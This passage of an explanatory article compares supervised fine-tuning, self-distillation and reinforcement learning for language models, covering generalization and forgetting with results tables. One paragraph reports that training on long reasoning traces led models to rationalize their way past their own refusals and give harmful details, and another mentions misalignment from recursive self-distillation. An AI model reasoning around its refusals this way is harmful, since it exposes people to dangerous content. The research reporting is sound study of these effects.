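Suppose a user asks for the current weather and the student wrongly calls a forecast function. The teacher is given a demonstration that uses the right function, so it assigns that function's name a much higher probability than the student does. The two mostly agree on the rest of the response, so training changes little there. SFT would also push the student towards the demonstration's exact wording. In a test on such function calls, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of the examples without the demonstration and all of them with it. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared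 with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT. A smaller divergence tends to cause less forgetting.

The method did well at teaching new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues wrote questions about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have learned about in pretraining. They also used indirect questions about consequences that the training questions did not mention, such as which countries needed international aid.

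| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Models trained with SDFT on three tasks in a row also kept their earlier skills, while models trained with SFT lost much of each skill once they moved to the next task. SDFT also worked for a reasoning model when the demonstrations contained no reasoning. On medical questions, SFT lowered the accuracy of OLMo 3 7B Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%. Training on responses that the teacher had written in advance did worse than SDFT, so a good teacher does not explain the whole gain.

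SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long, because the model has to write a response for each prompt. The base model must also be good at learning from examples in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and 7 points with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to use SDFT to turn an ordinary model into one that writes out its reasoning, because the teacher's responses are too similar to the student's. Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from teachers that had been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely fixed this.

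### Later tests and theory

Results from October 2026 cast doubt on how well SDFT teaches new facts. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) compared SDFT with SFT and with their own variant, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD). The table shows accuracy on function calls, which the models could already partly do, and on questions about news from after their training.

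| Model and task | Untuned | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B, function calls | 34.0 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, function calls | 36.1 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, function calls | 52.6 | 66.0 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, news | 1.5 | 36.8 | 10.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, news | 1.0 | 35.5 | 7.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 0.3 | 48.3 | 5.8 | 45.8 |

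Zhu and colleagues argue that SDFT fails when the student knows too little. If the student names the wrong country at the start of an answer, the teacher can correct that word, but every later token still builds on the mistake. This explanation is plausible, and the poor results for the two smaller models are consistent with SDFT's known need for a capable base model. Llama's function-calling results are different, because SDFT left the model worse than before training. Zhu and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, which may have suited SDFT poorly. The two studies also used different models and questions, so their disagreement about new facts remains unresolved.

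GCD avoids the problem by not using the student's own response. Student and teacher both process the demonstrated response token by token, but the teacher's prompt already contains all of it. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which assign some probability to alternatives such as "mass" for "weight". Where the teacher's predictions were uncertain, the student trained with GCD gave the demonstrated token an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.94 after SFT. Spreading a little probability evenly over all tokens helped much less, so the choice of alternatives matters. GCD stays close to SFT and reduced forgetting only modestly.

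In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) offer a theory of why self-distillation causes less forgetting than SFT. They model reasoning as a path through a graph, with easy steps inside clusters of similar statements and a few difficult steps between clusters. The teacher receives a hint about which difficult steps to take, so self-distillation changes the model's choices only at those steps. SFT trains every step on the demonstrated path, including easy steps that conflict with those needed for an earlier task. They prove that, in this setting, self-distillation preserves the earlier tasks, while SFT drives the probability of the conflicting old paths towards zero.

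The proof assumes that tasks never conflict at the difficult steps and that the base model already handles the easy ones, which excludes many possible failures. Self-distillation also keeps the base model's errors on easy steps, which SFT can correct. In an experiment with Qwen3 1.7B, self-distillation preserved the model's algebra ability while it learned probability, but SFT did not. However, the hints in that experiment changed the teacher's predictions at only one mistaken step, whereas a full demonstration can change them anywhere.

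Self-distillation doesn't always protect earlier abilities. *iSDFT* (2026) cites a study in which self-distillation increased forgetting when a model trained on a series of tasks. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) raises a concern about repeated self-distillation, even on harmless data. Each round's student supplies the next round's teacher, so a small unwanted change could grow.

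Self-distillation becomes RL when feedback on the model's own attempt replaces the demonstration. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's probability with and without the feedback, like the method that penalized the comma after "YES" when a user wanted a one-word answer. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 8B reached 48.8% with the paper's method, which used error messages and failed tests as feedback, and 41.2% with GRPO, which used only a score for each attempt.

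## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Claims that SFT is better or worse than RL often mix up three questions: what each method can teach a model, how well the model applies what it learned to new situations, and how much it forgets. A method can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each method can teach

RL can reinforce a good response only if the model produces one. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, samples G responses to a request and weights the update for response i by its advantage:

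$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here r is the reward. If every response fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that request. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight responses contains at least one success about 7.7% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success.

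A demonstration can supply a response that the model would almost never produce on its own. For example, RL could not have taught the base model that Benedict is in Hubbard County, because the model never gave that answer. Similarly, fine-tuning a Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved its mathematics more than training it with RL did. However, RL needs only a way to judge responses, so developers can use it on problems that nobody has a good solution to.

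Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything it could not already do occasionally. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that GRPO mostly raises accuracy on problems the original model sometimes solves, but describes the question as open.

A model may also fail to earn rewards because of how its responses are formatted. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied RL directly to a Llama 3.2 base model, and every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and gave their models ten steps of SFT before RL. Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers, using a different base model, found SFT unnecessary.

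### New rules for a familiar task

Chu and colleagues compared generalization on two tasks. In one, a card game, the model has to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always states the current rule. With a queen, a 6, a 4 and a 2, the training rule allows 10 + 6 + 4 × 2. Under the test rule, the same expression gives 26, so the model has to find another, such as 12 + 6 + 4 + 2.

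In the other task, the model follows written directions through a city. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast" and then has to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

The researchers gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then continued training from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation. The table shows the percentage of games won, or of navigation steps that were correct, under the new rules.

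| Task | Shared starting point | More SFT | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made the model worse in every case. RL always helped, but its gains in the card game were small. RL's gains were much larger when the rules stayed the same and only the images changed. Training on black cards with RL raised the model's success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

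The RL setup also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. With the same total computation, RL improved performance on the new card rule by only 0.48 points when the model had one attempt per problem, but by 5.99 points when it had ten. The benefit that the paper's title attributes to RL therefore depended partly on practice at correcting mistakes.

### Why the model ignored the new rule

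Lin and colleagues suspected that the SFT models could solve the problems but ignored the new instructions because the rule had never changed during training. They tested this with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" had to use numbers instead.

After SFT, Qwen2.5 7B solved 98% of the original Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt told it to use numbered commands. Scoring its answers to the new prompt by the old rule gave a success rate of 93%, so the model could still solve the puzzles but had kept using the old commands.

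Their remedy was to vary the rule during training. In Sokoban, each prompt assigned four random words to the four directions. They also trained models on written reasoning instead of answers alone. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's success rates in percent. The harder Sokoban puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes.

| Training | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, harder puzzles | Cards, J, Q and K as 11, 12 and 13 | Cards, five instead of four |
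| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on answers | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 89 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT on reasoning | 80 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 98 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 69 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

Varied rules fixed the problem with commands. They also raised success from about 24% to 70% when all face cards counted as 5 or 7, but barely helped when face cards took values above 10. The model had apparently learned to read the rule, but not to calculate with numbers it had rarely practised. Reasoning demonstrations helped more with these higher values.

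These results refute the idea that the SFT loss itself forces a model to memorize. They are weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, because the reasoning demonstrations came from a Qwen3 model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks. The SFT models may have copied a general method that the Qwen3 model learned through RL. The RL baseline was also sometimes weak. For Llama 3.1 8B, it solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, although it beat the best SFT model on five-card games, 37% to 23%. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the tests they reported, which inflates all the figures somewhat.

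### From mathematics to other subjects

A harder test is whether training on one subject improves performance on another. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, keeping only traces with correct answers. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at science and programming, and it was worse at following instructions. The results at that point would suggest that SFT doesn't generalize.

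The researchers continued training for eight epochs. On several tests outside mathematics, performance first fell, then recovered and passed the base model's level. Responses became much longer during the decline and shorter during the recovery. Early in training, the model often explored unproductive approaches at length. Later, it solved more problems with less exploration.

Longer training did not help with every dataset. The table shows Qwen3-14B's final scores after training on different responses. Countdown is the number puzzle, and the other datasets use the same mathematics questions.

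| Training responses | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath's short human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

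Base models often answer in the wrong format, so some of the improvement on GPQA could come from format alone. The demonstrations in the third row serve as a control because they also teach the model to answer clearly. They raised GPQA by only 4.2 points, so the traces seem to account for most of the 19.2-point gain. Countdown traces contain almost no science or advanced mathematics, but they contain checking and backtracking, which may be what transferred.

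Training on NuminaMath's solutions, which often skip steps, made the model worse on every measure. Model size also mattered. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics, and its responses stayed long, so it may have learned to write at length without learning to reason.

Training on the long traces also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The increase was much smaller after training on the same solutions without traces. In one example, the model began with a warning, reasoned that the request might be "for educational purposes", and then gave harmful details. A rule-based detector found such rationalizations in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including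 its own refusals.

SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning tests in a comparison that used the same base model, questions and number of updates. But the two methods used different amounts of computation, and the teacher's traces gave SFT information that the RL run did not have. The result still shows that RL doesn't always generalize better than SFT.

### How much the model forgets

RL has a clearer advantage in preserving a model's earlier abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared SFT and GRPO models that had learned the new task equally well. RL left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The difference was largest for mathematics, where even small gains from SFT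 came with large losses elsewhere.

GRPO had no KL penalty in these experiments, so nothing explicitly kept the model near its starting point. To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers built a small test they could repeat many times. They trained a simple network to classify images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an image of an even digit, so the network could answer in many different ways and still be perfectly accurate.

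The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language model experiments, the curve explained 71%. Developers can calculate the divergence without testing the model on old tasks.

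### A small example

Suppose the image shows an even digit, and the base model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 to the labels 2, 4 and 3. A new model could answer perfectly by keeping the even digits in their original proportions, always answering 2, or always answering 4. The table gives the KL divergence of each new distribution from the base model, with the new distribution as P.

| Distribution | 2 | 4 | 3 | KL divergence |
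| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Even digits in proportion | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The proportional solution makes each even digit 1/0.6 times as likely, so its divergence is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. Always answering 4 makes that digit ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.30.

If a developer labels every such image 4, SFT pulls the model towards the most distant of these solutions. RL rewards 2 and 4 equally, so the reward doesn't push the model from one to the other. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions with a reward of 0 or 1, RL converges to the correct solution with the lowest divergence.

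However, their best predictor of forgetting uses the divergence in the other direction, with the base model as P. In that direction, all three perfect solutions have an infinite divergence, because they give no probability to 3, which the base model chose 40% of the time. Real models rarely give a label exactly zero probability. If the proportional solution leaves 1% on the label 3, its divergence is 1.18. If the other model gives 98% to 4 and 1% each to 2 and 3, its divergence is 3.20. Both directions rank these two models in the same order, although they need not always agree. In the digit test, the two directions accounted for 96% and 93% of the variation in forgetting, so the mismatch between proof and predictor probably matters little there.

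The proposed explanation also implies that a model should forget little during SFT if the demonstrations stay close to what it already does. The digit task is simple enough that the researchers could calculate which perfectly correct labels diverge least from the original model. SFT on these "oracle" labels preserved more of the network's ability to recognize clothing than RL did. This is strong evidence that the choice of training responses matters more than the choice between SFT and RL. But nobody can calculate such labels for open-ended requests to a language model.

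### On-policy data or negative examples

RL differs from SFT in two ways: it trains on the model's own responses, and it makes bad responses less likely. Either difference could explain why RL causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the two effects. GRPO uses the model's own responses and penalizes bad ones. A simpler RL method learns only from the model's own correct responses. SFT uses only good fixed responses, while SimPO, a form of preference training, uses both good and bad fixed responses.

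The two methods that used the model's own responses behaved alike and forgot less than SFT. SimPO, which uses negative examples, behaved like SFT. Negative examples were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent forgetting, at least on this task.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They trained models with GRPO, with SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that here learned only from correct answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points.

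| Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but forgot roughly as little, except on IFEval. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference.

The rival explanation comes from Lai and colleagues (2025), who also found that RL forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues say that Lai's team credited negative examples, while Chen and colleagues say that they credited a particular way of calculating the advantage. The two accounts overlap because GRPO gives wrong answers a negative weight by subtracting the average reward. The experiments with RL on correct answers alone are evidence against both, though REINFORCE's larger loss on IFEval means that either factor may still make a smaller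 contribution.

Chen and colleagues found weaker support for the KL predictor. Across their smaller models, methods and tasks, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Part of the weakness may come from combining tasks. RL on Countdown moved Llama 3.2 1B further from its starting point than SFT on IFEval did (a KL divergence of 70.6 against 61.1), yet RL caused no forgetting, while SFT caused a drop of 26.2 points. If Countdown responses are longer, their divergence is summed over more tokens. But there were also exceptions within a single task. On MMLU, SFT on Llama 3.2 1B's own answers caused more forgetting than SFT on the larger model's answers, despite a smaller divergence.

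The poor results from training on a model's own answers are also hard to explain with the theory. Discarding the base model's wrong answers leaves its correct ones in their original proportions, as in the digit example, which should give the ideal training distribution. Chen and colleagues did almost exactly this, with five samples per question, and the models still forgot a great deal, possibly because SFT fits those particular samples instead of the whole distribution they came from. When they had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting. This takes less computation than RL, which needs new responses at every step.

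In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with RL also began to lose old behaviour when the new target was far from anything it already did. RL works by adjusting responses that the model already produces, which seems to explain both why it tends to preserve old behaviour and why it is limited in what new behaviour it can teach. A developer who needs to teach something entirely new may have to use demonstrations and protect old abilities by other means, such as self-distillation.

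### SFT as preparation for RL

Developers who run SFT before RL often choose the SFT checkpoint with the best test scores. Kang and colleagues tested this practice by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score quickly but gave a worse final model than training on a random selection. Repeating examples could also raise the SFT score without improving the final model. Mistral NeMo 12B's SFT score rose for four epochs, but its post-RL score stopped rising after two.

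A more accurate SFT model can be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. In a hypothetical example, model A always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem 30% of the time. A is more accurate, but GRPO cannot improve it, because each group of its responses is either entirely right or entirely wrong. B gives a mixture of right and wrong answers to train on for almost every problem.

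A measure called pass@k captures this difference by counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. With 64 attempts, A still solves 50% of the problems, while B solves nearly all of them. If a model gives n responses to a problem and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For Llama models trained for different lengths of time or on different amounts of data, accuracy after RL had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the SFT model's ordinary accuracy and 0.95 with its pass@64. Validation loss predicted accuracy after RL almost as well, at 0.94, although it is a poor guide to the quality of the SFT model's own answers. Overconfidence raises this loss and probably also leaves RL fewer ways of answering to choose from. Validation loss can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because each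 dataset has its own validation examples, but pass@64 predicted accuracy well for those models too.

Some repetition is still useful. In most of these experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. But too much SFT can do damage that RL cannot undo. When Chu and colleagues started RL from an overtrained checkpoint in the card game, the model kept applying the old rule, and its performance on the new one did not recover.

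Errors in the demonstrations can have little effect on a model's accuracy if RL follows SFT. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted errors into solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and fine-tuned the OLMo 2 1B base model on these solutions. They varied the type and position of the errors and the share of faulty examples, creating 361 training sets. Without RL, accuracy fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to 13.8% when every solution was faulty. After RL with GRPO, it was about 60% in both cases.

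They then replaced the solutions with three-line addition problems that showed only the required format, some with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems after RL, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

| SFT before RL | Accuracy after RL |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.0% |
| Full set of correct solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.9% |
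| Eight incorrect sums | 69.3% |

Larger sets of correct sums also reached nearly 70%, so the result for eight correct sums is probably unusual, and the gap between the last two rows is not good evidence that wrong sums are better. The more reliable finding is that a few examples of the format made RL work much better. The base model already solved 22% of the problems on its first attempt, so RL had many correct answers to reward once they were in a format that could be scored.

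Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between accuracy before and after RL. This is partly because the final results were so similar. Even the models trained on the worst set of corrupted solutions finished within two points of those trained on correct ones. Kang and colleagues, who found that the choice of SFT data did affect the outcome, used harder problems and long reasoning traces. If a model can already solve many of the problems, SFT may need to teach only a format that the reward program can read. When the problems are harder, the demonstrations also help determine which ones the model can solve often enough for RL to begin.
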